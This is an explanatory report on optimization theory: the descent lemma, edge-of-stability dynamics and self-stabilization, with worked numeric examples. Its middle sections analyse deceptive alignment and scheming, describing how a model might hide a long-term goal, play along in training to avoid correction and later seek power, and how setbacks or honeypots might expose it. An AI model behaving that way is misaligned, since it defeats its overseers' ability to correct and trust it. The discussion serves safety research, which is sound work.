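# Whether gradient descent improves a model at every step, and what temporary setbacks in training reveal

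## What gradient descent guarantees, and under which conditions

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts the numbers inside a network in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces a measure of error fastest. A result in optimization theory called the descent lemma guarantees improvement at every step, but only for one meaning of "improvement" and only under conditions that practical training doesn't meet. Actual training curves fluctuate and sometimes jump. Some arguments about hidden goals in AI systems nevertheless rely on the idea that every version of the model is a little better than the last.

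### Basic terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. A language model, for example, takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss on one example measures how wrong the output was. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0. The training loss, written L, is the average loss over all the training data.

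The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the training loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this list from the weights:

new weights = old weights − η∇L

The factor η is the learning rate, or step size.

Computing an exact gradient requires a pass over all the data for each step, so almost nobody does it. Practical runs draw a random sample at each step, called a minibatch or just a "batch", and follow the gradient of the batch loss, the average loss on that sample. Batches can be large in absolute terms. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of a language model with 375 billion weights. Each batch held about 33.5 million tokens, out of some 15 trillion in all of pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns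 to predict text). The software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, about every 250 steps so that the team could go back to it if the run went wrong.

Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the loss, one for each pair of weights, and it gives the curvature in every direction. For a model with 375 billion weights, it would have about 10²³ entries, so researchers work with summaries of it. The most important summary here is sharpness, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature of the training loss in the direction where it curves upward most.

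Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own behaviour instead of on fixed examples. The model, called the policy, chooses actions, a reward scores the outcome, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the later training of *K2-Horizon*, the policy acted in environments such as a sandbox or a search engine, and a verifier supplied the score.

### The descent lemma

Suppose the curvature of the training loss is at most β everywhere on the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. At the start of that line the loss falls by ‖∇L‖ per unit of distance, where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. The slope may turn upward along the way, but by no more than β per unit of distance. After a distance s it is therefore no higher than −‖∇L‖ + βs. The whole step covers a distance of η‖∇L‖, and adding up the slopes over that distance gives

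L(new) − L(old) ≤ −η‖∇L‖² + ½βη²‖∇L‖²

or, rearranged,

L(new) ≤ L(old) − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇L‖²

This is the descent lemma. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) proves it the same way, with the integral written out.

If η is below 2/β, the bracket is positive and the loss must fall, unless the gradient is already zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/β, which *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) describes as a popular criterion for choosing the learning rate. If η is below 2/β at every step, the successive models form a monotone path, a sequence in which the training loss never rises. In practice, it's more useful to fix the learning rate and calculate the corresponding limit on curvature, 2/η, called the stability threshold.

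Above the threshold, the right-hand side of the lemma is larger than the old loss, so the lemma allows the loss to rise but doesn't imply that it will. On a one-dimensional parabola, exceeding the threshold does make the loss rise.

### The threshold on a parabola

Take L = ½Sx², with a single weight x and the same curvature S everywhere. The gradient is Sx, so a step takes x to x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x. Every step multiplies x by the same factor and the loss by the square of that factor. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, begin their account of neural-network training with this example. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20. Starting from x = 1:

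| Curvature S | Factor 1 − 0.1S | x over three steps | Loss over three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 2.5, 0.63, 0.16, 0.04 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 7.5, 1.88, 0.47, 0.12 |
| 20 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.33 | 10.5, 12.7, 15.4, 18.6 |

At S = 15, the weight overshoots the minimum on every step but lands half as far away on the other side, so the loss drops by three quarters each time. The weights can therefore oscillate while the loss falls steadily. At S = 21, the weight lands ten percent farther from the minimum on each step. After ten steps the loss is nearly seven times its starting value, and on a parabola it will keep growing.

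With S = 15 and x = 1, the gradient is 15, so the lemma guarantees a drop of at least 0.1 × (1 − 0.75) × 225 = 5.625. The loss falls by exactly that amount, from 7.5 to 1.875.

With a second weight, the loss can keep falling for some time after the curvature crosses the threshold and training becomes unstable. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses a quadratic with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At η = 0.11 the threshold is about 18.2, so the steep direction is unstable. Each step multiplies the steep coordinate by −1.2 and the shallow one by 0.89. Suppose training starts at 0.01 in the steep direction and 1 in the shallow one. The loss falls for ten steps, from 0.501 to 0.087, because at first nearly all of it comes from the shallow direction. From the eleventh step on, the growing oscillation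 in the steep direction adds more to the loss than the shallow direction removes, so the loss rises.

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) replaces the lemma's inequality with an equation. One step of gradient descent changes the loss by exactly −η(1 − ηr/2)‖∇L‖², where r is the curvature in the direction of the step, averaged along the step with more weight on its beginning. The loss falls if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above it. Sharpness, by contrast, is the largest curvature in any direction. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) approximates the loss as locally quadratic and writes the curvature along a gradient step as a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. That average can't exceed the sharpness and may be far below it. In the two-weight example, it starts at about 1.7,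 while the sharpness is 20.

This also suggests a way to find the real limit on the learning rate without computing the Hessian. Kalra and colleagues try the optimizer's proposed update at different lengths to find the smallest learning rate at which the loss would go up. This usually takes only five or six evaluations of the loss, so the test is practical even for large language models.

### The conditions practical training breaks

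The derivation requires a gradient computed on all the data, an update that follows only this gradient, and curvature that stays under the bound for the whole step.

Training on batches breaks the first condition, because each gradient comes from only part of the data. The lemma still applies to the batch loss, with the batch's own curvature in place of β, so a small enough step of plain gradient descent will lower the loss on the batch that produced it. The lemma doesn't guarantee that the step will lower the loss on the rest of the data, and how much the sampling noise hurts has to be measured.

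Large runs also don't use plain gradient descent. *K2-Horizon* used the AdamW optimizer and shortened any gradient longer than 1. AdamW scales the step separately for each weight, shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay), and uses momentum, a running average of past gradients. Momentum alone makes the lemma inapplicable, because the step may point partly uphill, just as a heavy ball rolling through the bottom of a bowl climbs the far side before it settles.

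Optimizers that use past gradients, such as momentum and Adam, have their own stability thresholds. For the classic form of momentum at the common setting of 0.9, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues derive a threshold of 3.8/η on a quadratic, instead of 2/η. For Adam, the relevant curvature is that of the Hessian after the optimizer's rescaling, and weight decay slightly lowers the threshold, as Kalra and colleagues show. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained a small image classifier with ten optimizers that differ in how they use past gradients, none of them Adam-like. After one correction to the learning rate, the runs with small steps followed almost the same curves, and the curves separated only near the optimizers' thresholds. This is some reason to think the reasoning behind 2/η also applies to these optimizers, with a different constant. The guarantee is weaker, though,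 because staying below a momentum threshold stops the oscillations from growing without limit, but the loss can still rise on individual steps.

Curvature measured at the current weights can miss what lies further along the step. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) gives an example in which the weight hops back and forth over a kink. On the V-shaped loss L = |x| with η = 1, a weight at 0.3 jumps to −0.7 and then back to 0.3, so the loss alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 indefinitely. The curvature is zero at both points, so anyone who measured it there would conclude that every learning rate is safe. Many real networks also have kinks because they use the ReLU, a function that is flat on one side of zero and sloped on the other.

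The bigger problem is that sharpness changes during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that full-data gradient descent tends to increase it until it reaches 2/η, a regime they named the edge of stability. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model pretraining often sits at a comparable limit, though not when the learning rate or the batch is very small. Making η tiny could restore the guarantee, but people don't do this because it makes training slow. For one standard image classifier, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues report that it would take about fifty times as many steps.

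### Four things "the model improved" can mean

Suppose all the conditions hold and the training loss falls, as the lemma requires. Whether the model got better still depends on what one counts. "Improved" might mean a lower loss on all the training data together, a lower loss on the current batch, a lower loss on each single example, or a higher reward. The lemma, as derived above, covers the loss on all the data. Here is a made-up training set of three examples, before and after one step:

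| | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Example B | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Example C | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Average (training loss) | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The training loss fell even though the loss on C more than doubled. The batch loss and the training loss can also move in opposite directions. On a batch made up of B and C, the loss rose from 0.65 to 0.75. If the "before" and "after" columns are swapped, the loss on that batch falls while the training loss rises. Only the strictest meaning of improvement guarantees the other two, because if the loss falls on every example, it also falls on every batch and on average.

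A smaller learning rate η would not necessarily help C. For small steps, the loss on a single example changes by roughly −η times the inner product of that example's gradient with the average gradient. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the loss on that example rises, however small η is. The average loss can therefore fall at every step while the loss on one example keeps rising.

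This is common in real language models. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models of 14 million to 472 million weights and tracked the loss on individual tokens. Their measure of cancellation is 0 when all the losses move the same way and 1 when the rises and falls offset each other completely. (For the table above it is 0.625.) Early in training, around the point where progress slows abruptly, it climbed from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95, with the average loss still falling, decreases make up 52.5 of every 100 units of movement in the token losses and increases make up 47.5. They compared losses at one point in training with losses after twice as many steps, so the cancellation isn't just jitter from single batches.

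A version of the lemma also applies to reward. If an update follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, the curvature is bounded and the step is small enough, the expected reward must rise. But reinforcement learning estimates that gradient from a limited number of attempts, and because each update changes the policy, earlier attempts soon stop representing what the policy would do now.

A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a higher reward. Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions by choosing the answer to which it assigns a higher probability, and earns one point for each correct choice. An update changes the probabilities it assigns to the right answers from 0.51 and 0.10 to 0.49 and 0.40. The average loss drops from 1.49 to 0.81, but the score falls from one point to zero.

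## The argument that a hidden goal can form without any visibly worse stage

Writers on hidden goals in AI systems mostly don't distinguish loss from reward and just refer to performance in training. They worry about a model that performs well for the wrong reason. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, uses the term deceptive alignment only for a model that looks aligned in training because it is trying to look aligned, as a means to some other end. The running example is an agent trained to collect gold coins in a game. Suppose the agent ends up wanting as many gold coins as possible over all time and understands that training will change it if it misbehaves. Its best plan is to do whatever training rewards until nobody can correct it, and then pursue coins in its own way.

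Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time, so a chain of intermediate models leads to any such agent. One argument about this chain runs as follows:

1. Each update lowers the training loss, or at least doesn't raise it.
2. So each intermediate model does at least as well on the training data as the one before it.
3. So no stage along the way stands out as a failure on the training data.

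### Reachability and visibility

If every training step improves the model, training can never produce a goal that forms only by way of a model that does worse than its predecessor. Such a goal lies behind a loss barrier, a region of higher loss that a path of steadily falling loss can't cross. This is reassuring, since it rules out some bad models. But if a hidden goal does form, training performance gives no sign of it, so nobody can rely on the loss curve for a warning.

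The claim about reachability requires more than a loss that falls at every step. Suppose the loss is 1.6 at the current weights, 1.9 a little farther on and 1.2 beyond that. A single long step could land at 1.2 without any model in the sequence having a loss of 1.9. The conditions of the descent lemma rule out such jumps because its bound holds at every point along the step, not only at the end. Where the curvature is higher than those conditions allow, a step can cross a region of higher loss that never appears in the recorded losses.

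The claim about visibility is weaker than it sounds, because a model can be no worse than before and still be bad. A language model with random weights gives almost equal probability to every token, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its loss is about 11.5. A model with a loss of 9 is an improvement, even though it writes nonsense. An early agent could openly pursue the wrong goal without contradicting any of the premises, as long as the agent before it scored no better. The loss is also an average, so it can fall while the model gets worse on many individual tokens. The argument rules out only a drop in overall performance, and people can notice bad behaviour without one.

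### Deception in small improvements

Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, assumes almost explicitly that each step of SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the batch version) makes the model "maximally infinitesimally better at optimizing for the training objective". The analysis starts from a model that already has some idea of what training rewards and already pursues a proxy goal, a stand-in that overlaps with the intended goal. Xu then compares three places where training could end: a model with the intended goal, a model whose goal is to follow whatever the intended goal turns out to be, and a deceptive model. For each, Xu asks how much a small step toward it helps and how many steps it takes to get there.

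Repairing the proxy brings smaller and smaller gains. If it agrees with the intended goal in 99 percent of cases, only the remaining one percent can correct it. A model that should imitate what people would say does nearly as well by saying things that people find reasonable. Pointing the model at the intended goal runs into the same problem. If the task is to protect swans and the model has learned to protect white ones, only an example with a black swan can correct it. In this account, progress toward deception doesn't slow down in the same way. A language model learns how training works anyway, because some of the text it has to predict is about SGD, and once it has begun to deceive, anything more it learns about training makes it better at deceiving. In an illustration with invented growth rates, the model can deceive successfully from step 125, long before it has a reliable pointer to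 the intended goal, and after that there is no more training pressure to correct its goal.

Some of Xu's own examples fit badly with the idea that each small step lowers the loss. A driving model that avoids sudden changes in velocity may do better than one that tries to avoid "crashes" but has a poor idea of what a crash is. A model with a crude theory of how training rewards it may do worse by acting on the theory than by pursuing its old proxy. These are loss barriers, though perhaps small ones, and the second occurs on the way to deception. Xu also uses the reachability half of the argument directly. The simplest deceptive model would have an extremely simple goal, but there seems to be no path to it on which SGD would favour each step.

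Readers of the post objected mainly to the timing. One commenter argued that a model starts with no goal, so it has nothing to protect. If its training includes plenty of adversarial examples (cases chosen because a proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions), it will meet them before it has long-term goals or knows that it is in training. The commenter added that until the model is deceptive, caring about future reward doesn't help its performance and might hurt it. The post had already argued that a deceptive model with a good grasp of the objective handles adversarial examples just as well. That is true, but it doesn't address whether a model would become deceptive in the first place.

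Another commenter thought that whether anyone gets a warning also depends on the order in which abilities develop. A model that forms its goal when it understands the training objective but still reasons poorly would go through a period of clumsy, detectable deception, which people could notice even while the loss is falling normally. A model that reasons well from the start might skip this period.

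### Whether the route matters

The reachability half of the argument matters only if the route training takes affects where it ends, which Hubinger calls path dependence. Training runs with high path dependence can end in very different models depending on what each happened to learn along the way. If path dependence is low, similar runs end in essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

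Evidence is mixed on whether training is path dependent, meaning that the final model depends on the route training takes. When researchers fine-tuned several copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data, some copies handled new kinds of examples very differently from others. In reinforcement learning, the same set-up may succeed on one run and learn almost nothing on the next. Grokking is evidence for low path dependence. In grokking, a small network seems for a long time to learn nothing general about an arithmetic task and then learns the exact algorithm. Mingard and colleagues compared how often SGD finds a particular solution with how often random weights that fit the data would give the same solution. The two frequencies were fairly close, which suggests that the details of the route made little difference. In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and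 regarded high and low path dependence as ends of a continuum.

If path dependence is low, a barrier on one training path hardly matters, and the outcome depends on which finished model training favors. A deceptive model has an advantage in simplicity, because nearly any long-term goal is enough to motivate deception, but it is slower because it must keep working out that playing along is in its interest. Hubinger expects the simplicity advantage to outweigh the loss of speed.

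If training is highly path dependent, the likelihood of each kind of model depends on how long the path to it is and how much each step improves performance. In this argument, by the time a capable model understands its own training, it knows far more about what training rewards than its crude proxy goals reflect. Extending one of those goals from the current episode to all time immediately gives the model a reason to use that knowledge to earn as much reward as it can. Hubinger considers this a short, simple change that improves performance a lot. The alternative, giving the model a correct pointer to the intended goal, needs many rounds of correction.

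An audience member asked whether this kind of change, from old proxies to a pointer, could happen gradually. Hubinger thought it could, with a new circuit forming beside the old ones, doing better, and slowly taking over. Simple mathematics supports the takeover. The usual loss for language models is convex in the outputs, so blending the outputs of two circuits never gives a higher loss than the same weighted average of their separate losses. If the old circuit alone has a loss of 2.0 and the new one 1.0, a blend with ten percent of the new circuit has a loss of at most 1.9. So once a better circuit exists, shifting weight to it lowers the loss from the first step. Building that circuit is the difficult part, because while it has zero weight in the blend, nothing inside it affects the output and the gradient does nothing to improve it.

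One long reply gave two reasons to doubt that the deceptive route is easy. First, making a goal long-term may not be simple, because the model must already be able to plan that far ahead, and some proxies make sense only at a certain point in an episode (for instance, "start wrapping up my attempt"). Second, the model may not have surplus knowledge of the training objective. If it learns about the objective because that knowledge is useful to its goals, the goals will improve along with the knowledge, and pointing them at the objective should be about as easy as making them long-term. The commenter still considered deceptive alignment very possible, just less likely than the talk suggests.

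Hubinger claims that a deceptive model is "behaviorally indistinguishable during training" from a well-meaning one because it tries to be. This would be true even if the loss had often risen earlier in training. But the claim doesn't address what people might have seen while one kind of model was changing into the other.

### Whether small steps lead there

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "scheming" in a somewhat narrower sense, for a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and was produced by standard training on long real-world tasks. Scheming requires a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards an action's consequences.

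A model could acquire such a goal by accident. "Get gold coins over all time" earns as much reward as "get gold coins in this episode" until the two conflict, so the model may pick up the longer-term goal first and only later realise that performing well in training serves it. No stage in this process has to be worse than the one before, but the model may still visibly misbehave. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve it sometime in the next century. Training would penalise that, and anyone who read the letter would know something was wrong. Once the model understands its situation, it could avoid such behaviour on purpose, and the goal could no longer be caught this way.

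Alternatively, training might extend the goal because a longer goal makes the model play along. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a separately published section of the same report, calls this the "nearest max-reward goal" story. When the model comes to understand its situation, its goal probably doesn't yet earn as much reward as its abilities would allow, but it has all the knowledge it needs to play along. If turning the model into a schemer is the easiest way to maximize its reward, training will do that.

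That would be easiest mainly because so many goals would work. Almost any sufficiently ambitious long-term goal gives a model a reason to do what training rewards, while few goals earn full reward directly. The closest goal that earns full reward is therefore probably a long-term one, just as the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese if there are ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles. But training has been pulling the model towards the intended goal from the beginning, so the model may already be close to it. A real model may also have no separate goal that an update could replace. It may instead have a mix of habits and impulses aimed at the current episode, in which case redirecting all of them towards the distant future would take more work than refining them.

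The reachability premise creates a bigger difficulty for this story. Because a gradient reflects only very slight changes to the weights, Carlsmith concludes that there would have to be a continuous path from the ordinary goal to the scheming one, with every tiny change along it improving the reward. It isn't clear that such a path exists. If a model is curious about things within the episode and an update slightly extends the time its curiosity covers, that time still ends too early for the model to expect to outlast training, so it still has no reason to scheme. Hubinger's example removes the time limit all at once, which small steps may not be able to do. Carlsmith compares this to taking a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family and trying to make him devote himself to the far future by slightly adjusting his synapses.

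A made-up loss shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *a* be how well the model understands that it is in training and *h* how far its goal reaches beyond the episode, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose

L = 3 + 0.5a + 0.5h − 3ah

Either trait alone raises the loss slightly. The loss is 3 with neither trait and 1 with both in full, but every path from one to the other first raises it. At *a* = *h* = 0.1 the loss is 3.07, and even the best route reaches about 3.08 before the loss starts to fall. Now suppose that the model has reached *a* = 0.5 for an unrelated reason, such as having to predict text about machine learning. Any increase in *h* then lowers the loss, at a rate of 1 per unit. So the doubt is strong if training must build all the ingredients of scheming from nothing for their joint benefit, and much weaker if some of them arise on their own. Xu and Hubinger give good reasons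 to expect that an understanding of training will arise this way. It is less certain that long-term goals will, although Carlsmith expects developers to have incentives to instil them deliberately.

Carlsmith grants that the "nearest max-reward goal" story fails if small changes bring none of the benefits of scheming, but he doesn't want to rely on that premise. Similar intuitions have misled people before, as when they argued that eyes couldn't evolve through small useful changes, and a network has an enormous number of directions to move in. A little scheming could also arise by chance among the model's many drives, and training could then strengthen it because more scheming earns more reward. In that case, the lack of benefit from the first small changes wouldn't affect most of the growth.

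### Whether training would fix the old goal first

The idea that training takes small, immediately useful steps also supports an argument against expecting deception. One reply to Xu argues that to become aligned, a model needs to understand the intended goal and adopt it. To become deceptive, it needs that same understanding, plus a long-run goal and an awareness of its situation, and it must have these by about the time it understands the intended goal. If they arrive later, training will already have corrected its goal.

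A model might try to follow instructions within ethical limits but have some of the limits wrong. It can't pretend to meet the real standard, because it doesn't represent that standard as different from its own flawed version. When the flaw lowers its performance, the smallest fix is to improve that version. Building a second, separate and more accurate idea of the training objective, used only for pretending, would take a much larger change, and the first small piece of it would not improve performance. By contrast, a model whose goal is to make paperclips, and which has a separate idea of what its trainers want, already has everything it needs to start pretending. Language models seem more likely to resemble the first case, since they learn what instructions and ethical norms are before anyone trains them to pursue goals.

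This argument is good but incomplete, because a model can represent the intended goal perfectly in its knowledge of the world while something else determines what it does. It is also unclear how accurate the early understanding has to be. If it must be nearly perfect, a rough early version is just another proxy. Human raters also make systematic errors, so even a model that has learned exactly what training rewards may have learned to flatter them.

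Small steps can also entrench bad shortcuts. If every update has to reduce the loss immediately, training will tie the model's behaviour to whatever rough correlates of the intended goal are available early on, before the model understands the goal itself. By the time the model does understand it, the accumulated shortcuts may work so well that replacing them would reduce the loss very little. The premise that every update must help immediately is therefore consistent with both a model that steadily corrects its goal and one that keeps a wrong goal. The outcome depends on what the model learns first, which the premise doesn't determine.

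### Four tests for exposure

Models sometimes get worse during real training runs, so both halves of the argument need checking against actual cases. Reachability can be checked by comparing the original run with a second one, whose steps are small enough to keep the loss falling, to see whether it ends up with a similar model. Visibility takes more care to check, because a rise in the loss could have many causes.

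There is at least one way in which a setback might reveal a hidden goal. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to do extra reasoning, to get from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should perform well now. If a bad update damaged that reasoning and left the goal intact, the model might begin to pursue the goal openly. Of course, the update might equally well damage both, or neither. A setback counts as exposure, in the sense of making visible something that normal performance conceals, only if it passes all of these tests:

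1. It shows something specific. A coin-collecting agent that starts walking past the coins to the right-hand edge of every level has shown what it was following. An agent that walks into walls has only shown that it is broken.
2. It shows on inputs that someone examines. If a behaviour affects one token in 100,000 and raises the loss there by 2, the average loss moves by 0.00002. Nobody will find that on a loss curve, so somebody has to look at the outputs concerned.
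3. It lasts long enough for someone to catch it. With a checkpoint about every 250 steps, as in the K2-Horizon run, a disturbance that lasts 20 steps has about an 8 percent chance of coinciding with one, and otherwise no saved copy of the misbehaving model exists.
4. The behaviour was there before the disturbance. A large, bad update can create new behaviour as well as uncover old behaviour, and at the moment it appears the two may look identical.

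The last test is the hardest to apply. Researchers can restart training several times from a checkpoint saved before the setback, with the data in a different order each time. If a different oddity appears each time, the disturbances probably created them. If the same one keeps appearing, that is some evidence that it was there already, though similar damage might also have similar effects. Researchers can also test the earlier checkpoint directly, but a model that conceals a goal would probably pass ordinary tests, so a clean result proves little. A better option is a honeypot, a staged situation in which it seems to the model that it could misbehave without being caught. Hubinger guesses that honeypots would catch some early deceptive models but stop working once models became clever enough to recognise them.

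## An image classifier trained on all its data at once

Setbacks are easiest to explain in a small image classifier that learns by plain gradient descent, with every training example used in every step. There are no random batches, no momentum and no separate scaling for each weight, so if the training loss rises, the only possible cause is a step that was too long for the curvature along its path. In such runs the loss rises repeatedly but still falls over the long run.

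### The sharpness climbs to the threshold and stays there

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network had one output per class, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the main runs, the loss was the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between outputs and targets. They began with a learning rate η of 2/600, which puts the stability threshold, 2/η, at 600. After a brief dip, the sharpness rose for the rest of training, which they call progressive sharpening, but the network reached 99 percent accuracy before the sharpness reached 600.

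They then trained the same network with a learning rate of 0.01, which made the threshold 200, and paused when the sharpness reached it. When they resumed, the weights began to jump from side to side along the direction of greatest curvature, a little farther each time, as they would on a parabola that is too steep. At first the jumps were too small to matter and the loss kept falling. About 215 steps after the crossing, the loss spiked. On a parabola it would have kept growing, but here it came back down and continued to fall, with many smaller rises along the way. The sharpness stayed at 200 or just above it, a regime called the edge of stability.

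The sharpness stops there only because of the learning rate. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, and the sharpness immediately rose again until it reached the new threshold of 300. They also reset the learning rate at every step to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which makes the loss fall each time. A fixed learning rate that often made the loss rise did clearly better, because it allowed longer steps.

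Before the sharpness reaches the threshold, the learning rate mostly affects speed. A hundred steps at 0.01 take many of these networks to about the same place as fifty steps at 0.02. Both runs follow the gradient flow, the path gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. Each run leaves that path soon after its sharpness reaches 2/η, so the run with the larger learning rate leaves first because its threshold is lower. Some networks, including a small Transformer language model, didn't follow the gradient flow this closely even before the threshold, but their sharpness also rose to 2/η and stayed near it.

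Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening. It is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss (the negative log-probability that language models use), the sharpness usually drops at the end of training, once the network assigns high probability to its answers. Lee and Lee compared ten optimizers and found that progressive sharpening doesn't always happen. With the smallest learning rates, the sharpness ended below its starting value. But those runs had also barely reduced the loss, so they are weak evidence about networks trained to completion.

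### One cycle

Cohen, Damian and colleagues looked closely at a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They trained it on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 near step 2,900, and for the next 700 steps or so only one direction was unstable. In this stretch, the same sequence repeats:

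1. The sharpness rises above 200.
2. The weights oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, and each swing is wider than the one before.
3. The swings get wide enough to push the loss up.
4. The sharpness drops quickly, to below 200.
5. The swings shrink, the loss comes down, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

The parabola from the beginning of the report explains everything here except the rise and fall of the sharpness, since a parabola has the same curvature everywhere. The rise is progressive sharpening. The fall keeps training from diverging, and explaining it requires a loss whose curvature varies from place to place, as a network's does.

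### Why a wide oscillation lowers the sharpness

The weights are at w̄ + xu, where w̄ is the centre of the oscillation, u is the direction of greatest curvature and x is the current distance from the centre. Along u, the loss is roughly a parabola, L(w̄) + ½S(w̄)x², where S is the sharpness. If the centre moves slightly while x stays fixed, the loss changes both because L(w̄) changes and because the parabola gets steeper or flatter. The second effect is larger when x is larger, so when the weights are far up the side of a valley, moving to where the valley is wider can lower the loss.

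The gradient at the actual weights includes this effect:

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

Here ∇L(w̄) is the ordinary gradient at the centre. The term xSu pulls the weights back toward the centre and, because the step is too long, past it. The term ½x²∇S comes from the third derivatives of the loss, and ∇S points in the direction that increases sharpness fastest. Gradient descent subtracts η times the whole expression, so each step includes a gradient descent step on the sharpness, of size ½ηx². The pull toward the centre changes sign when the weights switch sides and nearly cancels over two steps, but the push toward lower sharpness adds up because it depends on x², which is positive on both sides.

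Damian and colleagues call this feedback self-stabilization and reduce it to two equations. Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. Then, approximately,

new x = −(1 + ηy)x

new y = y + η(α − ½βx²)

where α is the strength of progressive sharpening (how strongly the downhill direction also points toward higher sharpness) and β is the squared length of ∇S. The oscillation grows while y is positive and shrinks while it is negative. The sharpness rises while x² is below 2α/β and falls while x² is above it. With a change of variables, the smooth version of these equations becomes the classic model of predators and prey, in which foxes multiply while there are plenty of rabbits, eat too many of them and then starve.

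In the smooth version, a quantity stays constant over each cycle, and the size of the swings can be calculated from it. The table assumes that η = 0.01 and that progressive sharpening alone would add 1 to the sharpness per step. The balance size, √(2α/β), is written δ. The oscillation adds about x²/η to the loss, and the last column compares the peak of this extra loss with its value at the balance size.

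| Oscillation when the sharpness crosses 200 | Range of the sharpness | Widest oscillation | Peak extra loss, relative to balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ/10 | 181 to 219 | 2.5δ | 6.5 |
| δ/100 | 171 to 229 | 3.4δ | 11.7 |
| δ/1000 | 164 to 236 | 4.1δ | 16.6 |

A smaller oscillation when the sharpness crosses the stability threshold leads to a larger spike, because the sharpness has more time to rise before the swings are wide enough to bring it down. This helps explain why the first spike after a long quiet stretch can be large. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models the same feedback with one equation each for the oscillation's centre, direction and width. The model reproduces the loss spikes and overshooting sharpness of a Vision Transformer as it reaches the edge of stability. Based on the model, a possible remedy is to keep a small oscillation going on purpose so that self-stabilization starts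 sooner.

The two-equation account assumes a single unstable direction. In the Vision Transformer, a second direction reached the threshold near step 3,600, and a third reached it later. The oscillations then affect one another and often look chaotic, but the curvature along each of these directions still stays close to 200.

### How exact the threshold is

Self-stabilization explains why the sharpness returns to 2/η after reaching it. Litman gives a reason why training must get there at all, if it keeps moving. His exact formula for the change in loss can be written as a drop of ½d²(2/η − r) at each step, where d is the step's length and r is again the average curvature along the step. Over a whole run, these drops can't add up to more than the starting loss, because the loss can't go below zero. If the loss starts at 1 and η is 0.01, then once the squared step lengths add up to 1, the average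 of r, weighted by squared step length, must be at least 198, just under the threshold of 200. So in a run that keeps taking sizeable steps, the curvature along them must average close to the threshold, although single steps can be well above or below it. This doesn't apply to a run that settles early, like the one with a learning rate of 2/600, because its squared step lengths never add up to enough.

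The r in this argument can be well below the sharpness, and the difference matters in practice. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a range of optimizers, again using all the data in each step. With plain gradient descent at five increasing learning rates, the median sharpness at the edge was 0.90, 1.13, 1.25, 1.48 and 1.62 times the predicted threshold. With AdaGrad, an optimizer that shortens a weight's steps as its past gradients add up, it reached 21 times the prediction. With momentum, Adam and AdamW, the sharpness typically stayed slightly below each optimizer's own threshold.

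Their explanation is that an update doesn't have to point in the direction of greatest curvature. They suggest measuring the ratio of the loss increase caused by curvature along the update to the loss decrease predicted from the slope. At a ratio of 1, the two cancel and the loss doesn't change. The median ratio was never much above 1 for any of the optimizers. So 2/η is a reasonable limit on sharpness when the learning rate η is modest, but a rough one when it is large. The limit on curvature along the updates is much more reliable.

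### The smooth path underneath

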